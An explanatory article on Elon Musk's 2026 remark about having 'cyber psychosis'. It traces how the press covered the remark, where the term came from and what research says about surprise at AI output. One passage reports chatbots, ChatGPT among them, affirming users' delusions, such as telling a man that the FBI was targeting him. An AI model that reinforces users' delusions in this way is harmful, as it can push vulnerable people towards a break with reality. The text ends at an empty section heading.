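# Elon Musk's remark that he has "cyber psychosis"

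## What Musk said, and how it was reported

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an interviewer on 10 October 2026 that he had "a little bit of cyber psychosis", then added, "Maybe a lot actually." He said he had experienced it about half a dozen times that year. He was speaking about artificial intelligence at X Takeover, an event in Texas for Tesla owners and technology fans. Within ten days, news outlets had reported the remark in at least six languages. He said much the same on a podcast in December.

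"Cyber psychosis" is not a medical term, and Musk did not claim that a doctor had diagnosed him. But the phrase resembles "AI psychosis", which has both a grim meaning and a mocking one, and in much of the coverage writers chose which of the two to apply to his remark.

In medicine, psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it and that others in the same culture do not share. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing.

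"AI psychosis" is a loose term with several meanings. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Says He's Been Struggling With AI Psychosis*, an article for the technology site Futurism, gives two. In the serious sense, a chatbot sets off or worsens a user's delusions, sometimes to the point of a break with reality, and the worst cases end in self-harm or suicide. In the mocking sense, the term describes a technology executive who is too taken with AI and believes every claim about it. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), in *硅谷热议“赛博精神病”* (2026), adds a milder sense, which is astonishment, described with some exaggeration, at how fast AI is improving.

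### The event and the speaker

X Takeover began as Tesla Takeover, a series of gatherings that were limited to electric cars and sponsored by a club called Tesla Owners of Silicon Valley. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 edition, a one-day event in San Mateo, California, also covered SpaceX and Musk's other companies. It drew scores of longtime Musk fans, and Musk spoke by video link. The 2026 edition was in Texas, probably in Austin, judging by the keywords on one British news story. The coverage does not name the interviewer, and The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk admits he might be suffering from AI-delusions* (2026) mentions only "an interviewer". The audience was friendly, and people talk more loosely in front of admirers than in front of a regulator.

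When Musk praises AI in public, he is also praising something he sells. He founded the AI company xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 in an all-stock deal, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his businesses. The company makes the chatbot Grok, which is part of X, the social network Musk bought when it was still Twitter.

Musk's forecasts about AI are among the boldest in the industry. The Chinese columnist Song Tao (松涛) collected several from his 2026 interviews in *马斯克语出惊人，自爆多次精神错乱* (2026). Musk expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive within 2026. He expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2031, and thought money might have lost its meaning by 2036. Still, he does not seem purely enthusiastic about AI. Song Tao also reports that in mid-September Musk openly backed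 a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, for the whole industry to slow the development of its most advanced models.

### The passage itself

The conversation had turned to what AI can make, particularly music and video. Musk objected to the word "slop", the usual insult for low-quality machine-made content. "Calling it slop-core is a misnomer," he said, as quoted by the A.V. Club. "Frankly it's awesome-core." He called the music "really good" and seemed surprised that it showed taste: "Wow, AI can do good taste? That's pretty wild."

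Musk made the remark in the same part of the conversation. Landymore quotes him as saying, "I've got a little bit of cyber psychosis. Maybe a lot actually." "At various points this year," Musk added, "I've had AI or SI psychosis probably like half a dozen times."

Accounts differ on the order of Musk's remarks. According to The A.V. Club, he admitted to the psychosis and then immediately began praising AI music. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) gives the opposite order in *马斯克自曝：过去一年里，我大概经历了六次“赛博精神病”* (2026), its summary of the Business Insider story that brought the remark to public notice. In that version, Musk talked at length about the marvels of AI and then, unusually for him, about how it had made him feel.

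The order of the remarks affects what "psychosis" means. In the A.V. Club's order, Musk admits to a problem and then immediately relapses by praising the music, which makes a good joke. In IT Home's order, "psychosis" is his word for the amazement he has just described. IT Home states explicitly that the "psychosis" was his belief that AI can understand beauty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026) also ties the phrase to AI's "good taste", and Red Star News places it in the context of his surprise at AI's creative work. IT Home's version looks safer, though he may have praised the music both before and after.

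The quotations also contain little clinical detail. Musk doesn't mention any belief that turned out to be false, long nights with a chatbot, or harm to himself or anyone else. The only thing he calls hard to believe is that a machine can have taste.

### What "SI" stands for

The "SI" in "AI or SI psychosis" stands for "Super Intelligence", an abbreviation that would have confused an audience a month earlier. On 29 September 2026, eleven days before the event, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) after a White House summit with technology executives. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order was meant "to replace the term" artificial intelligence and the abbreviation AI. It told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications, Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business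 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump made the change because he dislikes the word "artificial", according to Novak (2026) in *Elon Musk Says 'Maybe Monarchy's Actually Underrated'*.

The order changed what US agencies call AI, but at first it changed little else, and chatbots themselves stayed the same. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions still applied until then, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, written for a privacy professionals' association.

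Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people, and a few readers of Musk's remark took it that way. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск заявив, що шість разів переживав «психоз від ШІ»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, explains SI as a hypothetical system that could surpass humans at many intellectual tasks. On that reading, Musk was claiming six encounters with something beyond human ability, a far bigger claim than the one he seems to have made.

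The other reading is much more likely. "SI" is the order's abbreviation, while people who mean the older idea usually write ASI, for artificial superintelligence. "AI or SI" also sounds like an old and a new name for the same thing. Musk had a recent reason to think of the new name, since he had been in Washington two days before the event to receive the National Medal of Science from Trump. Landymore, the A.V. Club and IT Home all take SI as the president's term. On this reading, "AI or SI psychosis" means "AI psychosis", with a reference to the White House's new name for AI.

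### From one story to many

Business Insider published its story on 14 October, four days after the event, and the rest of the press followed within hours. Almost all of the dozen or so stories trace back to that article, so they are not independent accounts of what Musk said. Futurism and the A.V. Club credit it, and IT Home condensed it for Chinese readers. The Russian political news agency APN (АПН) based *Маск рассказал, что у него бывают киберпсихозы* (2026) on Futurism's story, and InternetUA worked from another site's write-up.

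Musk may have confirmed the words himself. According to Red Star News, he reposted a clip of the interview on 15 October with a one-word reply, "yes". No other outlet covering the remark mentions this, and Red Star News could have confused it with a very similar reply from April, which IT Home describes, to a post about AI psychosis by the investor Marc Andreessen. Both replies may well have happened, but the October one is unconfirmed.

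### What the headlines added

Futurism's headline uses the word "struggling", which implies distress and an ongoing condition. Neither is in the quotation. Musk gave a count and a rough degree (a little, maybe a lot) and did not say that he minded. In the article, Landymore partly contradicts the headline by describing Musk as making the admission "seemingly as a badge of honor", though a person can be proud of a struggle.

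The A.V. Club went further, describing Musk as a man who "might be suffering from AI-delusions". A delusion is a false belief, and Musk didn't describe one. The article instead draws on the writer's view of him, citing conspiracy theories and too much screen time. That is fair as satire, but none of it reports what he said.

The following day IBTimes UK ran a second story, *Elon Musk Says 'AI Music Is Really Good'* (2026), whose headline said he "unironically" admitted to cyber psychosis. But its summary line said the remark had raised questions about what he meant, and if so, nobody could rule out irony. In Brazil, Jornal 24 Horas' *Elon Musk diz ter estar sofrendo episódios de 'psicose por IA'* (2026) stated just as flatly that he was joking, following the quotation with "brincou" ("he joked"), although its headline reads that Musk says he is suffering episodes of "AI psychosis".

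The headline of Song Tao's column differs from its text in the same way. The headline says that Musk has exposed his own repeated mental derangement, and it drops the qualifier "cyber". The text calmly compares each advance in AI to an earthquake in Musk's understanding, and supposes that he feels these shocks more strongly than most people because he works so close to the technology. Translation also made the remark sound more alarming. The English "cyber psychosis" sounds a little like science fiction, whereas the word in Red Star News's headline, 精神病, is ordinary Chinese for mental illness.

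Some outlets played the remark down instead. In Vietnam, VnExpress' *Elon Musk nói bản thân 'loạn thần vì AI'* (2026) ran in the health section but cited doctors who called the phrase fashionable technology talk, not a diagnosis. InternetUA says that people in the technology world often use the phrase as a joke or a provocative metaphor. That is true in general, but Musk may have used the joke to say something he meant.

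Jornal 24 Horas says the episodes happened while Musk was interacting with the technology, and Song Tao introduces the remark as Musk's personal experience of using AI. Musk doesn't say this in the quoted words. The addition is easy to miss, but it changes the meaning more than any adjective does. If the episodes did come on during sessions with a chatbot, the remark would be much closer to what psychiatrists worry about. Going by the quoted words alone, he could have had every one of them while listening to a song or reading the news.

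Some reports also contained plain errors, most commonly about the date. Musk said "this year" on 10 October 2026, which covers a little over nine months. IT Home, Red Star News, VnExpress and IBTimes UK changed this to the past year, which reaches back into the autumn of 2025. APN used both, with this year in its opening lines and the past year further down. Jornal 24 Horas gave the period as the previous twelve months in one place and as the whole of 2025, the wrong year, in another. The period matters because it determines which AI systems he was reacting to, and those of early 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026.

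Two outlets also misdescribed the setting, which was an interview in front of an audience at X Takeover, a gathering that began with a car club. APN says Musk made the admission on his social network, and the A.V. Club calls X Takeover "a Twitter event".

### The December podcast

Musk returned to the subject on an episode of the right-wing commentator Tim Pool's podcast, which went up on YouTube overnight between 6 and 7 December. Novak, writing for the news site Gizmodo, quotes him as saying, "I've had super intelligence, cyber-psychosis probably like six times this year." Musk then said that even for someone who sees it coming, it is "kind of like a punch in the face", which is the nearest he has come to an explanation.

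Two Russian state outlets give the context for those sentences. Pool had been arguing that AI could leave educated people feeling that their achievements were worthless and their lives wasted, once others who had made no comparable effort had the same access to resources. Musk was responding to that, according to РИА Новости's *Маск рассказал, что пережил "киберпсихоз" от ИИ* (2026), a report by the news agency RIA Novosti. RT en Español's *Elon Musk confiesa que sufrió "ciberpsicosis de superinteligencia"* (2026) has a longer version of his answer, in Spanish. In it Musk says that he, like many others, had predicted what would happen, that it did happen, and that the blow still stunned him. The Spanish matches Novak's English wherever the two overlap, so there is no particular reason to doubt the rest.

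In Texas in October, Musk used the phrase amid delight at AI music. With Pool, he used it in response to a point about people losing their sense of worth, and he described the feeling as being hit. Both times he was expressing surprise at what AI can do, though the surprise was pleasant in Texas and painful with Pool.

Musk also gives the same number in both, half a dozen in October and about six in a podcast released eight weeks later, each time after the words "probably like". He probably wasn't keeping count and used "six times" to mean "again and again", though it may be that nothing had stunned him in between.

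Novak introduces the quotation by commenting that AI seemed to be breaking Musk's brain in some ways, then says he is unsure whether cyber psychosis is the same thing as AI psychosis. He defines AI psychosis narrowly, as the belief that you are working on an incredible breakthrough just by talking to a chatbot, when the work is beyond what the chatbot can do. Musk had not mentioned a breakthrough of his own or a conversation with a chatbot.

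## Where the phrase comes from

Novak had good reason to wonder whether cyber psychosis is the same thing as AI psychosis, because the two terms have separate origins. "Cyberpsychosis", written as one word, comes from a science-fiction game in which people lose their minds after fitting too many machine parts to their bodies. "AI psychosis" grew out of a psychiatrist's question and a run of news stories about chatbot users. As quoted by The A.V. Club, Musk used both phrases at X Takeover, apparently to mean the same thing. The spelling in news reports doesn't clarify what he meant, because he was speaking aloud and journalists chose whether to write one word, two words or a hyphen.

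### The Cyberpunk games

Mike Pondsmith's tabletop role-playing game Cyberpunk first came out in 1988. Players control characters who live in a violent future city and can buy implants, such as sharper eyes, stronger legs or blades that slide out of the arms. Characters who get too many implants develop cyberpsychosis. PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 mod turns you into a real Edgerunners cyberpsycho* describes it as a mental disorder whose symptoms are loss of empathy, impulsive outbursts and extreme violence.

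*Humanity & Cyberpsychosis*, an unofficial online guide to the Cyberpunk RED edition, explains how the rules calculate this. Every character has an Empathy score and starts with ten Humanity points for each point of Empathy. Each implant lowers Humanity by an amount the player rolls on dice. As Humanity falls, so does Empathy, which always equals the tens digit of the remaining Humanity.

In the guide's example, a character has 44 Humanity and therefore an Empathy of 4. The character buys Wolvers, a set of retractable claws that reduce Humanity by the total of two six-sided dice, and the player rolls a 5. Humanity falls to 39 and Empathy to 3. A roll of 4 would have left Humanity at 40 and Empathy at 4.

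Two dice average 7, so a character who starts with 60 Humanity would run out at about the ninth such implant. The guide suggests how to play the character as Humanity falls. In the twenties, the character feels detached and has outbursts, and below 20 the character sees other people as obstacles. At zero, the game master takes over the character permanently, and there is no cure. Before that point, a character can pay for therapy, which takes at least a week and can restore two dice of Humanity, or have an implant removed and regain half the Humanity lost to it.

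Besides losing Humanity through implants, a character can lose it under a set of optional rules by working for a corporation, or by eating badly in a big city, which the guide attributes to information overload. Seeing a true friend restores some. In a Reddit comment that the fan-run Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces, Pondsmith said cyberpsychosis also requires "an inherent susceptibility". He compared it to drinking, saying that plenty of people drink a lot at parties and do not become alcoholics.

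The word reached a much larger audience through the video game Cyberpunk 2077 (2020) and the animated series Cyberpunk: Edgerunners (2022). According to the gaming site Destructoid, the disorder threatens the characters in the series as they add implants, whereas the player in the game meets "cyberpsychos" on side missions but never risks becoming one. A later update penalised players for fitting too many implants but still did not give them cyberpsychosis, as Pro Game Guides' *How does Cyberpsychosis work in Cyberpunk 2077 2.0?* explains.

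*The Humanity Stat* (Cowell, 2026), an essay on an Imperial College London website, applies the game's idea directly to AI. It compares relying on AI to installing implants, because each step makes sense by itself and the danger comes from the total. The essay credits the Humanity score to Cyberpunk 2077 when it comes from the tabletop game, but this mistake doesn't affect the comparison.

The game's cyberpsychosis is a poor match for what Musk described, though. It builds up slowly, happens once and makes people cold, while Musk spoke of half a dozen separate occasions and of being delighted by a song. Even so, the game's meaning appeared in news coverage. In *马斯克自曝：过去一年经历了6次“AI精神病”*, a report for the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, Huang (黄, 2026) explains Musk's phrase partly as the derangement of people who immerse themselves in virtual worlds or replace large parts of their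 bodies with machinery.

### From an editorial to the headlines

The other term comes from psychiatry. In November 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He offered this as a hypothesis, and like Pondsmith's rule, it concerned people who were already susceptible. By August 2025, chatbot users, their relatives and journalists had been writing to him, mostly with anecdotes. He called for systematic research in a new editorial, subtitled *From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

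The cases had reached the press a few months earlier. In May 2025 Rolling Stone reported on people who were losing partners and relatives to spiritual fantasies developed with chatbots. In June The New York Times profiled users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, who had become convinced that it was channelling spirits or exposing secret cabals, or that it had come alive. Futurism reviewed transcripts in which ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read CIA documents by telepathy.

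At first people often said "ChatGPT psychosis", as Futurism did in a headline at the end of June. By 20 August, the BBC was using "AI psychosis" in the headline of a report that a Microsoft executive was worried about such cases. That version could apply to any company's product, which may be why people later extended it so easily to enthusiasm for AI in general. Doctors have objected to the term, and even the medical article *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* treats it as a description, not a diagnosis.

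### The investor's posts of July 2025

The technology industry said little during the first months of this coverage, according to *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* (Wilkins, 2025). In mid-July 2025, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI claimed in a series of posts on X that he had used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency". He said it had "negatively impacted over 7,000 lives" and "extinguished" 12 more.

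Other people in the industry were alarmed. A software engineer who had worked at Apple and Twitter asked the investor's friends and family to check on him, adding, "He doesn't seem alright." Some replies were much less kind. Wilkins detected a fear behind the jokes that if this could happen to a wealthy investor after too many prompts, it could happen to anyone. The investor did not answer a request for comment, and strangers could not tell from his posts whether anything was wrong with him.

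Until then the stories had been about members of the public, whom an executive could think of as unlucky or already ill. The investor was a colleague with money in the company whose product he was using. His posts led people in technology to start using the term "AI psychosis" about one another, and some used it as a joke from the first day.

### An insult

By August 2025 the jokes were also aimed at the companies selling chatbots. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted a toddler's parent who asked on TikTok why anyone would "invent a new form of insanity and then charge people for it". The parent was complaining about "ChatGPT psychosis" in its serious sense.

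*AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an essay published the same month, made a similar joke about believers in AI. It describes the investor Marc Andreessen passing on posts about how AI will soon destroy the value of human labour, and asks how anyone who took such talk seriously could avoid going a little mad. The essay suggests that generative AI offers "a kind of psychosis-as-a-service", a play on "software as a service", the industry's name for programs that customers rent by subscription. The madness here is believing the industry's forecasts, rather than having delusions about spirits or secret agencies.

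Andreessen was the target again in early May 2026, after he published his standing instructions for his chatbot. He ordered it never to praise his questions and to tell him at once when he was wrong, which seems a sensible precaution against flattery. He also told it that it was a world-class expert in every field and must not make things up. Critics found it naive to think that telling a chatbot to be accurate would make it so. In Defector's *You should never be the most sycophantic participant in a conversation with a chatbot*, the editor Alberto Burneko called the instructions at least something akin to AI psychosis, and Futurism repeated the charge alongside other people's mockery.

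The insult also came from inside the industry. Later that month, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, applied the term to fellow chief executives (Angelo, 2026, *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof*).

### A boast

According to IT Home, people in technology adopted the label with pride after others had used it to mock them. The dates match this order only roughly, because the boasting began while the insult was still spreading.

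The musician Claire Boucher, known as Grimes, was early to say she had had AI psychosis. She is Musk's former partner and has children with him. In or shortly before December 2025, she posted that AI psychosis was "more fun than not having AI psychosis". The film artist Reid Southen replied that it had killed people. Landymore reports in *Grimes Says She Has AI Psychosis, Recommends You Should Get it Too* that she answered that it would not be so common if it weren't fun, and said, "I've had it (might still have it)." She conceded that the technology could be "absurdly dangerous".

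Grimes's meaning is closer to the serious sense than anything the executives said later. She speculated that the machine might really be alive, and that AI companies might be causing the psychosis on purpose to discredit people who think so. She was still undecided on 6 March 2026, in the conversation that became Interview Magazine's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus*, where she treated the term both as a smear against her opinion and as a possible reason to distrust it. She complained that people accuse you of AI psychosis if you worry about the rights of AI systems. A little later, after saying she believes these systems are sentient, she added, "I might have AI psychosis. I'm biased."

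Eight days later, Garry Tan used the phrase Musk would later use. Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and he was speaking at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's programme listing, *Featured Session* (2026), dates the session to 14 March. According to the technology site DevStyler, Tan said, "I have cyber psychosis," and added that he thought a third of the chief executives he knew had it too.

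Tan was joking, and his figure of a third obviously didn't come from a survey. He used "cyber psychosis" to mean being unable to stop working. He said he was sleeping about four hours a night because he was so excited about working with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He said he had rebuilt a startup that had originally taken ten people, two years, $10 million of investors' money and a drug to keep him awake. He reported no strange beliefs, though he may have overestimated how much he was getting done.

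In August The Spectator Australia (2026) mocked a startup founder for this kind of excitement. He had spent a four-hour hike through the California redwoods talking to ChatGPT, and then said he had got more done than in eight hours at his desk.

In April 2026 Andreessen posted on X that there are three states, which Huang gives in English as "AI Euphoria", "AI Psychosis" and "AI Psychosis Psychosis". Musk's one-word "yes" was a reply to this post. The first two states look like stages of the same excitement. The third might be a more extreme stage, or a jab at people obsessed with diagnosing AI psychosis in others. Musk may have been agreeing with any of this, or just enjoying the joke. Either way, he knew the term six months before X Takeover.

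On 8 May, within days of being mocked for his chatbot instructions, Andreessen posted another line, preserved on the site TraeAI: "The opposite of AI Psychosis is AI Cope." "Cope" is internet slang for a comforting story people tell themselves to avoid an unwelcome fact. He probably meant that people who play down AI are fooling themselves, and that he would choose AI psychosis if those were the only two options. The post reads like an answer to his critics, though he may not have intended it as one.

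Andreessen also promoted the expression "AI Psychosis As A Service", or AIPAAS. Huang and Red Star News both credit him with the idea, while IT Home says only that he championed it. IT Home's version is safer, because the essay mocking him had used nearly the same words the year before. None of the three says when he used the expression. Red Star News's own interpretation is that AI companies supply a service that leaves customers wildly excited, or even out of touch with reality. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he presumably meant it as praise.

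The same three Chinese reports mention a party in May 2026 where the guests chanted, "One, two, three, AI psychosis!" They don't name the host or the place. By chanting the term, the guests showed that they had adopted the insult, and Red Star News calls it a badge of honour.

By August, people in technology were using the same vocabulary for habits that hardly involved chatbots. Konrad (2026), in *'Maybe I'm Psycho'*, asked founders and investors whether it was worth following technology gossip on X all day. "Maybe I'm psycho," replied Shensi Ding, who runs the startup Merge, before saying how much she loved it. Olivia Moore, an investor at Andreessen's firm, said her own justification might "all just be cope". Others still used the vocabulary as criticism. Shortly before Musk's remark became news, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir accused Silicon Valley of a collective psychosis.

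When Musk told a friendly crowd in October that he had cyber psychosis, he was using a joke at least seven months old. He could have picked it up from Tan, Andreessen or Grimes, who had not meant the same thing by it. Musk used Tan's wording, but Tan meant that he couldn't put the tools down, while Musk meant that he was amazed by their output.

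## Shock at what AI can do

In RT en Español's version of his December answer to Tim Pool, Musk said he knew what was coming but it left him dazed anyway. His surprise is odd, given how much he expects of AI.

### The forecasts

The Economist released a long interview with Musk on 23 July 2026, eleven weeks before X Takeover. In the transcript, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (The Economist, 2026), he guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, after which "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. He thinks people are unlikely to be in control by 2036, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of a far cleverer species. Interviewer Zanny Minton Beddoes asked several times how his companies would survive in such a world. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal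 Questions in Wild New Interview*, thought his answers did not stand up to scrutiny.

Beddoes also reminded him that a year earlier he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk replied that the risk was "not zero", but that he could see no way to stop the technology and had decided to look on the bright side. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he said. According to a summary published with *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a shorter transcript, he stood by the 10 to 20% estimate, but he never repeats the number in the exchange itself.

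Musk's predicted dates for AI have slipped before. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 and would exceed all humans together in five years (2029). In July 2026 he still put that second milestone five years away. On 31 August he posted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027.

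Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a regular critic of AI forecasts, says Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a little unfair, because the new forecast covers all work done on a computer and no other work. Marcus is right that the 2025 forecast did not come true. He says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each forecast and got no reply.

Musk has a record of expecting too much too soon, so AI ought to disappoint him more often than it amazes him.

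### Predicting an event and predicting a feeling

Psychologists have found that people are bad at affective forecasting, the prediction of their own feelings. In the well-known study *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Elizabeth Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied a permanent post. The professors expected a large difference, but the researchers found only a small one among people who had already been through the decision.

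Gilbert and his collaborator Timothy Wilson call this the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect us. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the effect comes from how researchers ask the questions. People tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias holds up despite this objection.

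Either way, the impact bias doesn't explain Musk's remark. People usually overestimate how badly something will affect them, as the professors did, but Musk seems to have underestimated it.

A more modest explanation from the same field is that people can know what will happen and still be wrong about how it will feel. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance showed this in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001). Women who imagined a job interviewer asking sexually harassing questions mostly expected to be angry, but women who faced those questions in what they believed was a real interview were more often afraid. Musk's case looks similar. In July he planned to enjoy the ride, and in December he compared it to being hit.

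Research on how feelings fade also fits his count of about six episodes. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people get over an event by making sense of it, after which it stops holding their attention. Musk describes amazement that wore off and came back, presumably when AI did something he had not yet got used to. In July he told The Economist that AI could do something new and amazing almost every week. At that rate he would have seen about forty such things by the time he spoke in October, so most of them did not stun him.

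Musk's shock can also be explained without a psychology of feelings. A person can forecast the total intelligence of machines and still be surprised by which ability arrives next. Musk may also believe his forecasts less firmly than he states them, since being stunned when a prediction comes true suggests some doubt about it. By contrast, IT Home relays a story from Shyam Sankar of Palantir about AI researchers who took up smoking because they were sure AI would cure cancer. If the story is true, those researchers fully believed their forecast.

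### Whether listeners can tell

AI music surprised Musk in October, and researchers have tested such music on large numbers of people. A common method is a musical version of the Turing test. As *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes it, listeners judge whether a person or a machine composed a piece, and the researchers may tell them the truth about the source, tell them nothing, or mislead them.

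In the largest such test, the streaming service Deezer (2025) hired the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each participant heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and judged whether each one was. 97% of participants failed. Afterwards, 71% said the result surprised them and 52% said they were uncomfortable that they could not tell. So at least a milder form of Musk's reaction was common. The fieldwork ended on 10 October 2025, exactly a year before he spoke at X Takeover.

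The 97% failure rate is strange, though, because it seems worse than chance. Deezer didn't say in its announcement what counted as failing, but presumably anyone who got at least one of the three tracks wrong had failed. Someone tossing a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so only 87.5% of coin-tossers would fail. If every listener had the same chance of being right about each track, a 97% failure rate would put that chance at about 31%.

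People who couldn't hear a difference would do about as well as a coin toss, so something must have pushed the listeners towards wrong answers. Many may have called all three tracks human, which would automatically count as a fail. The human track may also have misled them. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three samples were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. An old, unfamiliar recording might well sound like the odd one out to modern listeners.

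The survey had 9,000 listeners but used only three pieces of music, so its results are stronger evidence about those three than about AI music in general. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has developed a tool for detecting AI tracks and applied for patents on the technology.

In a more careful test, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of Humanity*) played listeners two songs, one human and one AI, and asked them to pick out the AI one. Ordinary users had made the AI songs with Suno, a commercial song generator, so the researchers could not choose examples that suited them. The researchers also randomly varied how similar the two songs were. Listeners did better when the songs were similar. When two songs share a style, the remaining differences are easier to hear, and the listeners' comments were mostly about the voices and technical details of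 the sound.

So people can sometimes recognize AI music when they have a good comparison. Few people listen to music that way, and the generators have had another year to improve.

### Whether listeners like it

Listeners who fail to spot an AI song don't necessarily enjoy it, and the evidence on whether people enjoy AI songs is mixed. The German broadcaster DW reports that "Walk My Walk", by an entirely AI-made act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard country chart in November 2025. But the chart tracks digital sales, and a song needs few buyers to top it now that most people stream their music.

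By Deezer's own figures, AI tracks made up 34% of the music arriving on the service each day in November 2025, about 50,000 tracks, but only around 0.5% of plays. Up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties, so genuine listening to AI tracks could have been as low as 0.15% of all plays. The share is low partly because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, which makes listeners less likely to find them.

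People's reactions also depend on whether they are told that a work was made by AI. In *AI Composer Bias* (2023), Daniel Shank and colleagues told some listeners that a piece of music was by an AI and others that it was by a person. Listeners liked classical pieces less when they thought an AI had composed them. The label made no difference for electronic music, perhaps because listeners already expect it to sound like a machine. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar prejudice about pictures in *Humans Versus AI* (2023). All the images were made by AI, but people gave higher ratings to the ones labelled as human work.

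*AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, compared poems by ten famous poets with imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the imitations higher overall, although they gave poems lower ratings when told they were AI-made. The readers were not poetry experts, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand.

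Musk knew that the music he was praising came from AI. Most people in these experiments judged work less favourably when it was labelled as AI-made. Musk may like such work more because he owns an AI company, though nobody has tested owners of AI companies.

### Whether the machine has taste

Musk said the music was good and took it as a sign that AI has good taste. None of the listening tests can establish that it does.

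A record producer with good taste can hear twenty versions of a chorus and keep the right one. Taste in this sense is mostly choosing well, which is a separate skill from making good things, and many fine critics can't write a song. A fair test of a system's taste would give it songs by people and machines, hide the names, and compare its choices with those of good judges.

With AI music, people usually do much of the choosing. Someone might reject a generator's first three attempts, then keep the fourth and post it. Other people share the songs they enjoy, and eventually one reaches Musk. Suppose only one in a thousand of the 50,000 AI tracks arriving at Deezer each day were excellent. That would still be 50 songs a day, enough for a playlist of two or three hours. Musk would never hear the other 49,950, and anyone who heard only the playlist would think the AI had wonderful taste.

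An experiment can avoid most of this sifting. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) used AI songs from a single round of generation, with no editing. The songs people praise on social media are rarely made this way.

There is a case that AI has taste, however. A music generator makes many small choices in each song, and if it always chose badly, it would produce noise. Programs can also learn to predict what people like. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Yuval Kirstain and colleagues collected people's choices between pairs of AI images made from the same request, and trained a program to predict them. It named the preferred image about 70% of the time, slightly more often than human experts did. Whether that counts as taste depends on how much you respect popular taste, since the program had learned to guess what most people would pick.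 That skill would help a radio programmer more than an artist.

That program was also separate from the ones that made the pictures. Musk had heard what a song generator can produce, but a good song is not evidence that the generator could have picked it out from other songs. His surprise at the song was reasonable, but he went too far in crediting the machine with taste.

### A scientist with the same feeling

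The computer scientist Donald Knuth had more reason to be shocked, because Anthropic's chatbot Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks. In 2026, at 88, he opened a note called *Claude's Cycles* with the words "Shock! Shock!" He was delighted, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

Not everyone would take it so well. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a problem and then watches an AI solve it has a concrete reason to feel the loss of worth that Pool described to Musk. Musk has less reason to feel it, because he owns some of the AI systems.

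Mathematicians also have an advantage over Musk because they can check whether a proof that amazes them is correct, for example by having a computer verify every step. No program can verify that a song is beautiful, so a listener who feels overwhelmed by one can't tell from the feeling whether the AI has taste or somebody threw away a thousand worse songs.

### Whether the shock is a mistake

Being stunned when AI does something remarkable is not in itself an error. It would have been stranger if Knuth had felt nothing. The feeling is also unlike a delusion, because it usually weakens as the person learns more.

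Such shock can still mislead. A forecaster whose expectations are about right should sometimes be surprised by how much AI can do and sometimes by how little. Musk expected too much in his forecast for the end of 2025, but if all six of his surprises were at how much AI could do, they would suggest that he had been expecting too little.

Both can be true, because the two kinds of surprise feel different. A good song written by AI surprises you when you hear it, but nothing happens on 31 December to make you notice that AI hasn't become smarter than every human. Nobody counts disappointments like that. If Musk judges the speed of AI by how often it has stunned him, he is leaving out every time it was late.

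## Too much faith in AI among executives

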